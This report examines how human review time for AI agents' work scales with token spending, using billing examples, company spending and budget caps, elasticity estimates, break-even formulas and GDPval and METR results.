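# The cost of verifying AI agents' work as spending on agents grows

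## What is being spent on agents, and what has to be checked?

The cost of verifying AI agents' work is the effort people and machines put into finding out whether anyone can rely on it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little or no human input between steps. Software companies use agents to write and repair code, and researchers and analysts use them to search the literature, run analyses and draft reports. After the agent's computation is paid for, someone still has to decide whether to use the output.

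Model companies charge for computation by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes (a short word, or a piece of a longer one). What their customers pay to run models, as opposed to training them, is called inference spending or token spending. Verification, which is everything that people and machines do to establish that a piece of work is sound, has no comparable unit of measurement. One part of it is review, in which a person or a model reads the work and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. The review load is the total human hours that review requires in a given period. Companies that are buying many more tokens than a year ago want to know how their review load will change.

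Most of the measurements come from programming, where software logs every change and every token. Many also come from companies that sell tokens or tools for counting them.

### One task, from instruction to merge

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of a well-specified request in its documentation: add input validation to the login function in a particular file. Writing that instruction might take a developer a minute, or much longer if the developer also specifies which inputs the function should refuse and supplies test cases.

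Then the agent starts to spend money. It searches the repository (the store that holds a project's code), opens the login file and the files that depend on it, and sends what it finds to the model. In Claude Code's plan mode, it then stops and proposes an approach, which the developer reads and approves or corrects. Anthropic recommends this for complex work because a wrong start leads to expensive rework. After approval, the agent edits the file, runs the tests, sends any failures back to the model and tries again. Each round adds to the bill for tokens and, by a smaller amount, for the machine that runs the tests. The developer can watch and interrupt, or do something else.

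When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that goes through review before being merged into the shared version. (Meta's engineers call it a diff.) Automatic tests and security scans run again, which costs more money. A colleague reads the change and asks, say, why the function now rejects email addresses with a plus sign in them. The developer answers or tells the agent to fix it, and the colleague looks again. This stage can be long even without agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other people's studies, cites a figure from Google that a developer spends about 60 minutes actively shepherding an average change between sending it for review and submitting it, not counting the reviewer's time.

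So most of the tokens are used in the middle of the task, while people spend most of their hours at the start and end. The token bill also leaves out a fair amount of spending. Bhati's list of these other costs includes the isolated machines in which agents run, automated test time, security scans, rework, and incidents caused by faults that pass review and reach users (escaped defects).

In a research task, the agent also uses tokens as it searches, reads and calculates, but it delivers a report instead of a pull request. There is often no test suite to run, so the reader has to do more of the checking.

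### The parts of verification

Checking the login change involves several different jobs, and they take up time for different reasons.

The reviewer first has to understand the request. Someone who does not know why the login function needed validation cannot tell whether the agent validated the right thing. Understanding the request takes almost no effort for the developer who typed it, but a colleague has to reconstruct it from the pull request's description, which the agent may well have written too.

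Next, a reviewer has to read the result, and the time this takes depends on more than its length. Changing twenty lines in a function that runs for every user can require the reviewer to read several hundred unchanged lines around them. Running the result is the easiest part to automate. Anthropic advises users to give the agent test cases or an expected output so that it can catch its own errors before a person has to ask for a fix. This replaces some human time with token use, but a person still has to judge whether the tests check anything that matters.

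Tracing evidence means following a claim back to what supports it. In code, the claim might be that all tests passed, and the evidence is a log. In a research report, the claim might be a percentage with a citation, and the reviewer has to open the cited paper, find the number and check whether the report correctly describes what it measures. Tracing a one-line claim can take anywhere from half a minute to half an hour.

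Then the reviewer decides, using a standard that should vary with the stakes. Bhati suggests that a high-risk change may need independent analysis of the code, tests written by both people and machines, a review by the code's owners and a trial release to a few users, while a low-risk change to documentation needs far less. Finally, someone answers for the decision. This takes no time when things go well, but if the login page locks out a tenth of the customers, someone has to explain why the change went live. Knowing they may have to explain a failure affects how carefully people do everything else. Bhati lists accountability among the purposes of code review, along with finding defects, keeping the design coherent and spreading knowledge of the code through the team.

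People do some of these jobs while the agent is still working. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns. Pull-request statistics therefore leave out a good deal of verification.

### How a token bill adds up

A coding agent calls the model many times during a task, and each call can involve four kinds of token at four prices. Output tokens, which the model generates, cost the most. Input tokens are text the model has not yet processed. The other two kinds exist because agents send the same text repeatedly. The provider can store text in a cache the first time (a cache write) and charge much less for reusing it (a cache read). In its autumn 2025 price list, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the input price for a write to a five-minute cache, twice the input price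 for a write to a one-hour cache, and a tenth of the input price for a cache read.

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and their token costs, gives an example in its report on the first half of 2026, using the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus model. An agent has 40,000 tokens of fixed context, made up of its instructions, its tools and part of the code. On each of two turns, it also takes in 10,000 tokens of new text and produces 15,000 tokens of output.

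| Token type | Price per million | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache write (40,000 tokens) | $6.25 | $0.25 | – |
| Cache read (40,000 tokens) | $0.50 | – | $0.02 |
| Input (10,000 tokens) | $5.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Output (15,000 tokens) | $25.00 | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Total | | $0.68 | $0.45 |

Without the cache, the standing material would have cost $0.20 on the second turn instead of $0.02. Output makes up two thirds of the bill for the two turns, but two turns are too few to conclude that customers mostly pay for what the model writes.

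Real sessions look different, because the example keeps the standing material at 40,000 tokens and a real conversation grows. Claude Code, as Anthropic explains, sends the full conversation with every request, and each use of a tool sets off another request. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the history. By the end of *n* steps the agent has re-sent *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of old text. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the session contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text and nearly five million tokens of repetition, or 98% of the total. Double the number of steps and the distinct text doubles while the repetition roughly quadruples. (In practice the tool summarizes older history when the conversation gets too long, which slows the growth.)

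Jellyfish's customer data are consistent with this. Cache reads made up 96% of all tokens, and the code the model wrote made up 0.4%. In dollars, cache reads and writes were about 83% of the bill and generated output was 16%, because output costs more per token. At Opus prices, a million tokens of that mix would include 960,000 cache reads costing $0.48 and 4,000 tokens of code costing $0.10.

Those proportions depend on prices, which change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, so a cache read now costs a fortieth as much as fresh input. At these prices, the same 960,000 tokens read from cache would cost $0.19, and the same 4,000 tokens of code would cost nearly as much, $0.16.

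### The growth in spending

At a typical company in Jellyfish's data, the median user's spending rose from about $5 a month in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. Spending was very uneven across users. In May 2026, more than half of all users spent under $100 a month, while the mean was $248 and the 99th percentile was $2,452. The heaviest user's spending reached, and at times exceeded, $12,500 a month, which Jellyfish takes as a junior developer's salary in the United States.

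Anthropic's figures are of the same order but show slower growth. Its current documentation puts the average cost of Claude Code in business use at around $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave $6 a day, or about $50 to $60 a month, with 90% below $12 a day. The monthly cost has therefore perhaps tripled or quadrupled. Anthropic counts people who are already using the tool, so much of Jellyfish's sixteenfold rise presumably comes from people who had barely started in August 2025.

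OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives newer figures from its marketplace, through which developers reach models from dozens of companies. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on the platform grew 52-fold, spending grew 8.4-fold, and the average price per token fell by 84%. Access keys that behave like agents sent 79% of all tokens in November, up from 19% the previous December, and accounted for 54% of the spending. In October these keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, against 6 for keys that behave like a person typing, and 99% of their tokens were input. OpenRouter's customers rely heavily on cheap models with openly available weights, so its prices do not represent the whole market, but the high share of input matches what Jellyfish found among engineering teams elsewhere.

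Falling prices did not bring bills down for most of this period. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributed this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The pattern weakened in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports a four-week comparison in November in which token use on OpenRouter rose by 39% while spending stayed roughly flat.

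### Budgets and overruns

Few companies had budgeted for this spending. In spring 2026, Gergely talked to developers at 15 businesses for *The Pulse*, a column for software engineers. At a finance company, users reached a planned limit of $100 each in three to five working days. A large technology firm raised its budget limits several times in April alone. At a start-up of about 15 people, monthly spending per developer rose from $200 to $3,000 in half a year. Some developers at a fintech company of about 5,000 people were spending $500 a day on Claude Code. The engineer who reported this said code review was now the bottleneck, because the team would "not blindly trust AI" to do it. Around half of those Gergely spoke to had decided not to restrict spending and to start measuring its results. The usual alternatives were spending caps and cheaper default models.

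Uber, the best-known case, used a leaderboard to encourage its staff to use AI as much as possible, and spent its AI budget for the year within about four months. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Uber responded with a cap of $1,500 a month per employee. The Chinese business column 江瀚视野 (2026), in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, citing Bloomberg, specifies that the cap applies to each tool separately, so an engineer with two tools could spend $3,000. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, adds Meta and AT&T to the companies with caps, and reports that Amazon scrapped its leaderboard of AI use. In October, Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending*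 (2026). Even $100 a day comes to about $2,000 over a working month, many times what Jellyfish's median user spent in May.

龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* summarizes findings from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which talked to more than 50 companies and concluded that press stories like these had badly overstated the problem, and that Meta and Uber had suffered from poor incentives and loose management. Among customers of the expense-management company Ramp, the top 1% of firms spend about $90,000 per employee per year on AI, the top 10% about $7,300, and the median firm $136. Most of the companies SemiAnalysis talked to had still set hard caps, but the amounts varied. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, which some heavy users ran through in four days, while Stripe and Workday allowed about $2,000. One American airline sets no personal allowance and charges tokens to projects in proportion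 to the revenue it expects from each.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of review load

An agent's bill is a bad measure of how much there is to check. Nearly all the tokens in an agent's session are old text being sent back to the model, and no person has to read them. Even the output includes a lot that a reviewer never opens. Anthropic charges the output rate for a model's thinking, which is the reasoning it produces before its answer, and the thinking allowance for one request can be tens of thousands of tokens.

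The bill can also rise with no change in the work. One founder told Gergely about a colleague who got the caching wrong and ran up about $10,000 in a week. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 at the same price per token, Jellyfish found that an identical workload cost 40% more because the new model's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) cut the same text into more pieces. Anthropic estimates that teams of Claude Code agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when each agent plans before it acts, and a team may still deliver only one pull request. Careful checking can also raise the bill. Customers who pay by the token get a five-minute cache by default, so it expires if a developer spends ten minutes checking the agent's plan. In Jellyfish's example, the next turn would then cost $0.25 for the standing material instead of $0.02.

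Some tokens are spent on work that nobody would want to review. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for Google's software-delivery research programme DORA, mentions reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to keep their position on a company leaderboard. Conaway objects to such leaderboards because a token count measures what goes in and is very easy to inflate. Jellyfish also found that, beyond a modest level, extra tokens bring few extra merged pull requests.

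Spending can also understate how much work has to be checked, which is the more dangerous error. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, first reported in August that Uber's AI bill had stopped growing. According to Sina Finance's *尽管使用量激增，优步仍削减人工智能成本* (2026), weekly agent requests had risen to 9.4 times their February level, while total AI spending had been flat since April. The cost of a session had fallen by 52% from its June peak, and agents were submitting more than 70% of the company's code changes. A manager who judged the review load by the bill would have thought it had barely changed since the spring.

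A tiny share of tokens can still be a lot of text. In Jellyfish's data, Claude Code users at the 90th percentile of usage used about 170 million tokens a week in the first half of 2026. If 0.4% of those tokens were generated code, that would be 680,000 tokens, or roughly 68,000 lines at ten tokens per line. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 0.4% and the 170 million come from different datasets and agents overwrite much of what they write before anyone sees it. But no reviewer reads tens of thousands of lines a week carefully, and if even a tenth of them reached pull requests, a colleague would have a hard time keeping up.

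Pull requests are a closer measure of what reviewers have to check, and the share opened by autonomous agents varies widely between companies. In Jellyfish's data, the share was about 2% at the median company in spring 2026. At the 90th percentile, it rose from 10% in January to 35% in April.

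## How does human review time grow with token spending?

Nobody has directly measured how human review time grows with token spending. Model providers bill for every token and repositories log every merged pull request, but companies do not record how long reviewers spend on each one. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found no earlier study that followed token spending and output in the same engineers over time. Its own study of engineers at the programming-tools company JetBrains stops at commits (saved changes to the code), before review begins. Any figure for review time therefore has to combine measurements made for other purposes with a guess about how long each review takes.

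### Breaking the review load into parts

The review load is a product of three quantities:

review load = token spending × outputs per dollar × review time per output

Human review time equals dollars spent times outputs per dollar times review time per output. This holds by definition, since the dollars and the outputs cancel. An output is anything a person has to accept or reject, which in most of the data means a pull request. Suppose a team spends $10,000 a month, gets one pull request for every $50 and takes half an hour to review each. That makes 200 pull requests and 100 hours of review a month. Doubling the spending leads to 200 hours only if the team still gets one pull request for every $50 and each one still takes half an hour to review.

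Economists describe this kind of relation with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. For large changes the usual form uses logarithms. If spending goes from *S*₁ to *S*₂ while the review load goes from *R*₁ to *R*₂, then:

elasticity = ln(*R*₂/*R*₁) ÷ ln(*S*₂/*S*₁)

If the elasticity of review hours with respect to token spending is 1, review hours grow in proportion to spending. At 0.5, quadrupling spending doubles review hours. At 0, review hours stay the same as spending grows, and below 0 they fall. This elasticity is the sum of the elasticity of output and the elasticity of review time per output, so we can estimate the two separately.

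### An estimate from Jellyfish's data

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies. In the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent least used about $3 worth of tokens each and merged 11 pull requests on average. The fifth who spent most used $1,822 and merged 23, or 2.1 times the output for about 600 times the spending. If every pull request takes equally long to review, the elasticity of review time with respect to token spending is ln(23/11) ÷ ln(1,822/3), or about 0.12. If each of the heavy spenders' requests takes 50% longer to review, their review load is 3.1 times as large and the elasticity is about 0.18.

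These are small numbers, but spending has grown a lot. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favor of handing review to agents, cites an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, or roughly five hours a week. At an elasticity of 0.12 to 0.18, a tenfold increase in spending would add 1.6 to 2.6 hours to that baseline. The sixteenfold increase that Jellyfish's median user had in ten months would add 40% to 65% to review time.

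The estimate depends heavily on the $3 figure. Developers who spend that little in three months hardly use agents, and dividing by an amount so close to zero makes the ratio unstable. If they had spent $30 and merged the same 11 requests, the elasticity would be 0.18 before adjusting for longer reviews.

The data are also cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one time. The heavy spenders may always have merged more, or may work on newer code, in which case the extra 12 requests are not all due to tokens and the estimated elasticity is too high. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. At the company it studied, early adopters of AI tools were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

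Counting rejected work, by contrast, would raise the elasticity. Jellyfish counted only merged requests, but somebody usually has to look at a request before turning it down. Tessl, a developer-tools company, reports that Jellyfish found that about 80% of human-written requests get merged, compared with about 60% of AI-generated ones. If the light spenders wrote everything by hand and the heavy spenders had agents write everything, the light spenders would have opened about 14 requests and the heavy spenders about 38. The elasticity would then rise to 0.16, or 0.22 with the longer reviews. This is an extreme case, and probably an outdated one, because Jellyfish found that the gap in merge rates closed during the spring.

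The 50% is an assumption, and nobody has timed reviewers closely enough to replace it with a measurement. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, after controlling for size, but that includes waiting time. Both figures suggest that 50% is on the high side for changes of equal size. But the changes are not of equal size, since the median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61 between early 2025 and April 2026.

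Finally, an estimate based on pull requests would miss the time people spend checking other material. In a JetBrains survey that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, technical staff had used their coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of evaluations, most often for data analysis, brainstorming and research. More than half of all respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

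### Ten times the tokens, or twenty?

Jellyfish found that the median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, while the top tenth used about 69 million and had about twice the throughput. Merging twice as many requests at ten times the tokens each takes about twenty times as many tokens in total, which gives an elasticity of 0.23. Jellyfish's summary, "nearly ten times more tokens for about two times the throughput", misstates these figures by presenting the tenfold gap in tokens per request as a gap in total tokens. That would give an elasticity of 0.30, well above the estimate from dollars.

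Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the elasticity of output with respect to spending from the difference between Jellyfish's lowest and highest tenths of users. They estimate it at 0.15, which means that ten times the spending goes with about 40% more output.

### Following the same people over time

Agarwal and colleagues were able to compare each engineer's output across weeks. JetBrains routes every call to a coding agent through one gateway that counts tokens, and they matched five weeks of these counts, from the summer of 2026, with the commits of 404 engineers. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual, and about 8% more than colleagues who used half as many tokens. Because the two results are so close, differences between people cannot be the whole reason output rises so slowly with spending.

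He et al. come closest to observing spending and review load in the same setting. They followed a mid-sized software company that did not limit its developers' token use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

| Source | Comparison | Spending | Output | Elasticity of output |
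|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | Lowest and highest fifths of developers | 607× | 2.1× (merged pull requests) | 0.12 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Different engineers | 2× (tokens) | 1.08× (commits) | 0.11 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Same engineer, different weeks | 2× (tokens) | 1.10× (commits) | 0.13 |
| He and colleagues | Same company over nine months | 20× | 1.7× (pull requests) | 0.18 |

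The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but the figures are averages of widely scattered data. At JetBrains, among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. The 95% confidence interval for the same-engineer figure runs from 0.03 to 0.32. Engineers also chose how much to spend, so doubling everyone's budget might not produce 10% more commits.

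The elasticity of 0.18 from He and colleagues' company probably understates how fast review load grows with spending. If review time kept pace with the length of the median request, the elasticity would be 0.36, and ten times the spending would take a reviewer from five hours a week to eleven and a half. This estimate is a little too high, because the growth in length goes back to early 2025 and the spending figures only to July. Over the same months, the company was also phasing out another coding tool, Cursor, which the spending figures leave out. Some of the spending on Claude Code must have replaced spending on Cursor, so total spending grew less than twentyfold.

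The elasticity estimates give the hours that review would take at the old standard, but a company can lower the standard and spend far fewer. Total pull requests at He and colleagues' company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. But the share of requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that a person looked at rose about 2.4-fold.

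### Where extra tokens buy more output

A single elasticity also assumes that doubling a small budget has the same proportional effect as doubling a large one. Jellyfish thinks the returns come early. Among Cursor users at 324 companies, it found that the first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 merged pull requests per million tokens, and each later increase in usage with well under one. Output fell slightly between the third and fourth fifths of users. If Jellyfish is right, a company adds most to its review load when it gets non-users started, and little when heavy users spend more.

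He et al. found that in the months after adoption, developers in the top quarter of AI use roughly tripled their pull requests relative to developers who never adopted AI. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. At JetBrains, the week-to-week correlation between tokens and commits was 0.01 for the lightest users and 0.37 for the heaviest.

Part of the conflict probably comes from Jellyfish's first step, which appears to start from zero tokens and zero pull requests. That would credit tokens with work people would have done by hand anyway. The comparisons within the same developers deserve more weight, although high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it. They are also more worrying for reviewers, because the heaviest third of users at JetBrains, whose output does rise with their spending, accounted for 79% of all tokens.

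How extra spending affects review time depends a good deal on whether it buys more pieces of finished work, more agents running at once, or more effort on each piece.

### More finished work

In most of these data, a developer starts each task and can only think of and describe so many in a week, which is one plausible reason output grows so slowly with spending. An agent that picks up bug reports by itself does not have this limit. If each report costs about the same to fix, ten times the spending produces ten times the pull requests. If review time per pull request is also constant, total review time grows in proportion to spending, an elasticity of 1.

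Some companies are moving in this direction. In Jellyfish's August 2026 figures, autonomous agents accounted for 48% of pull requests at the top adopters. People still look at most of this work. AI tools were the only reviewers of 0.7% of merged requests at the median company, and of 3.5% or more at the companies that rely most on AI-only review. The measure leaves out requests that had no review. An elasticity estimated from early 2026, when developers started most tasks themselves, could badly understate the review load at a company where agents account for about half of pull requests.

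### More agents at once

A developer who runs several agents at once has to answer their questions, correct them and notice when they go wrong. If each running agent needs a person's attention for a fraction *a* of the time, one person can keep at most 1/*a* agents busy, or ten agents if each needs a tenth of the person's time. Up to that limit, supervision time grows in proportion to the number of agents. Beyond it, agents have to wait for the person, and spending can grow only if the company hires more people or the agents need less attention.

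Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* suggests that developers usually run one agent at a time. Over 30 days of Claude Code records, 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more. Even the last group spent over 80% of its active time with a single agent. Across all companies, only 6.1% of active time involved more than one.

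Jellyfish Research suspects that human attention is the limit, and a value of *a* around one half would fit the 84%. Tight budgets or habit would also fit it. The records cover a single tool and do not show whether a person's agents were working on the same project. They also leave out sub-agents, which an agent starts on its own within a session, so a user with one visible agent may be paying for several.

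A developer can also leave an agent alone for longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* divides Claude Code use into turns, each covering the agent's work between two human inputs. The median turn lasts one minute, while the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had a person actively involved for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length.

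Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for equally long turns with heavy supervision. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that power users know how to set agents up to work without help. The difference could equally arise because people step in when a task is going badly, or because the closely watched tasks needed less code. Jellyfish also acknowledges that it cannot tell an interruption from helpful extra context. Some long turns involved very little work. In one, the agent spent over three hours waiting for automated tests to finish.

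The time saved on supervision may be spent later on review. At 1,000 lines an hour, which is fast, reading 11,800 lines would take nearly twelve hours. Perhaps nobody reads that much. The longest 0.1% of turns led to an average of only 0.18 merged pull requests each, so much of what agents write in them may never reach a reviewer, or may do so as part of a later change.

Few studies measure supervision time directly. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried to infer this time from the messages that seven METR technical staff typed to Claude Code. The method works less well when one agent starts another, because a model's instructions can look exactly like a person's.

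### More effort on each piece of work

Many tokens produce nothing new to review. Bhati describes an experiment by Wu, Anderson and Guha, who had five models solve the same problems in four programming languages. In languages they handled less well, the models repeatedly wrote code that would not compile, and they sometimes kept revising solutions that already passed the tests. Early attempts at SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, used 27.2 million tokens on average, but a reviewer still has just one piece of work to check per attempt.

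Something similar happened at JetBrains when a new model came out during Agarwal and colleagues' study. In weeks when engineers used the new model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that up to two fifths of all token use did not vary with commits. This is an upper limit on the share unrelated to commits, which includes exploration and planning as well as waste.

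If an agent spends the extra tokens on running tests and fixing what fails, it may hand over better work and save the reviewer a round of comments. The elasticity would then be negative. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a company can also pay for an AI reviewer, which replaces some hours of human review with token spending. But more tokens don't always mean better work. In the benchmark studies that Agarwal and colleagues survey, accuracy peaks at an intermediate cost, and failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. A reviewer who learns that a small change took an agent 20 million tokens therefore has some reason to read it more carefully.

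### One check for several steps

Longer runs can also save human time by reducing the number of times someone has to check the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, using the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present the findings. The data scientist could have AI do the three middle steps one by one and check each result, or have AI do all three in a row and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call a series of steps that AI does without a check in between an AI chain.

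Let *t* be the human time needed to write the instructions for a step and check its result, and *q* the probability that AI gets the step right. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so a single step costs *t*/*q* of human time. In a chain, the worker spends time only on the last step, but every step has to succeed:

expected human time = *t* (last step) ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

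Suppose each check takes 30 minutes and AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Checking three steps separately takes 3 × 30/0.9, or 100 minutes on average. Chaining the steps and checking only the final result takes 30/0.9³, or 41 minutes. If AI succeeds only half the time, separate checks take 180 minutes and the chain takes 240, because the worker keeps getting bad reports and starting again. When all checks take equally long, a three-step chain saves time if AI succeeds at each step more than about 58% of the time, and a ten-step chain if it succeeds more than about 77% of the time.

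Demirer and colleagues do not include token costs, but these are easy to add. If every failed attempt means rerunning the whole chain, three chained steps at 90% reliability use about 23% more tokens and 59% less human review time than three separate steps.

In this model, a firm might also give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist can fetch the data by hand in 10 minutes, while having AI do that step alone would take 33 minutes of human time. Fetching by hand and then chaining the other two steps takes 10 + 30/0.9², or 47 minutes, while the full chain takes only 41. As AI gets better, the arrangement that needs the least human time can change abruptly from several checks to one, so human time may fall in jumps instead of steadily.

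To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues combined a database of occupational tasks with Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. The steps done by AI tended to be next to each other, and AI did fewer of the suitable steps in jobs where those steps were scattered. This supports the claim that the order of steps matters, although the researchers relied on a GPT model to work out that order for each occupation. The data do not include checking time, so the results provide little evidence about it.

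Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the final report takes the same effort however many earlier steps AI performed, and that the check reveals whether all of them succeeded. These assumptions are the model's weak point for predicting review time. A well-written report can look fine even if it is based on the wrong data. To find the error, the data scientist would have to trace the numbers back through the analysis to the source, which takes longer with every step that nobody checked. If each of the two unchecked steps adds 15 minutes to the final check, the chain takes 82 minutes instead of 41, and most of the time saved over separate checks is lost.

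## Is checking an agent's code cheaper than writing it?

Checking an agent's code usually takes less time than writing the same code by hand. But some attempts fail, and the developer has then paid for tokens and review and still has the task to do. Whether an agent is worth using for a single task therefore depends mainly on the cost of doing the work by hand, the token cost, the review cost and the acceptance rate (the share of the agent's attempts that pass review).

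### The break-even rule

Call the cost of doing the work by hand *H*, the token cost *T*, the review cost *R* and the acceptance rate *p*. A developer who tries the agent once, and does the work by hand if the attempt fails, can expect to pay:

expected cost = *T* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Every attempt costs *T* + *R*, and the hand work comes on top only after a failure. Using the agent pays if the total is less than *H*, which simplifies to:

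*T* + *R* < *p* × *H*

If a task would cost $400 of a developer's time, and each agent attempt costs $95 ($20 for tokens and $75 for review), then at an acceptance rate of 50% the agent saves an average of $200 of hand work per attempt, for a net saving of $105. At 20%, it saves only $80 of hand work, which is less than the attempt costs, so the developer would do better without the agent. The agent breaks even at an acceptance rate of 95/400, or about 24%.

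If the tokens were free, the break-even rate would fall only to about 19%, and the task would still cost at least $75 as long as a person reviewed the result. Halving the review cost while tokens stay at $20 would lower the rate more, to 14%.

A developer can also keep rerunning the agent until an attempt passes. This takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is (*T* + *R*)/*p*.

| Acceptance rate | One try, then by hand | Same, with free tokens | Retry until one passes |
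|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $415 | $395 | $475 |
| 50% | $295 | $275 | $190 |
| 80% | $175 | $155 | $119 |
| 100% | $95 | $75 | $95 |

Retrying has the same break-even rate as trying once, because (*T* + *R*)/*p* < *H* is the single-try inequality rearranged. Retrying saves more than a single try above that rate and loses more below it.

The retry formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a task that an agent has failed once is probably harder than average. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half. Its acceptance rate is still 50%, but retrying a failed task never works, and trying twice before doing the work by hand costs about $343 instead of $295. A reviewer who tells the agent what was wrong can improve the odds of the next attempt, so for most tasks the second attempt's chance of success is probably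 somewhere between zero and that of the first.

### Review time in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* paper (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation to estimate how much time models could save professionals. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

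The average task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. The experts reported their own times, and other experts checked these reports. Reviewing took 109 minutes, about 27% as long, and cost $86. Software measured the review time when graders first saw a task. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work as the acceptance rate.

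| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed of the model alone | Speedup with one try | Speedup with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished its work 90 times faster than an expert, but counting the time the expert spent reviewing the output and redoing unacceptable work, using it made the expert only 1.12 times faster. A model saves time only if the expert can accept more than about 28% of its work, so GPT-4o made the expert slower and o4-mini barely saved any time.

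The acceptance rates probably underestimate how often everyday work would be accepted, since a result can be usable without beating an expert's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an employer rejected only that share of the losing deliverables, the acceptance rate would be about 82% and the speedup with one try about 2.2×.

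GDPval's calculation also assumes that an expert throws away a failed draft and starts again. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the speedup assuming instead that fixing a bad draft takes no time, and got 3.6×. This is an upper limit for any model with GPT-5's speed, however good its work, because the expert still spends 109 minutes on review. Newer models can get closer to the limit, but an expert who reviews everything can exceed it only by reviewing faster.

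The 109 minutes may be too high or too low. GDPval's graders had to compare at least two deliverables for a task they had not set, and a person checking one answer to their own request might be quicker. But the graders would not be held responsible for a mistake, and a reviewer who is responsible might take longer. Most of the tasks are also not programming, so the 27% is only a rough guide to code review.

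### Repairs and missed faults

A developer who rejects a patch (a set of changes to code) can often repair it instead of starting over. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its staff examined 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, compared with the 1.3 hours that the original developers took for the whole task. For the four patches that passed the project's tests, the estimate was 26 minutes.

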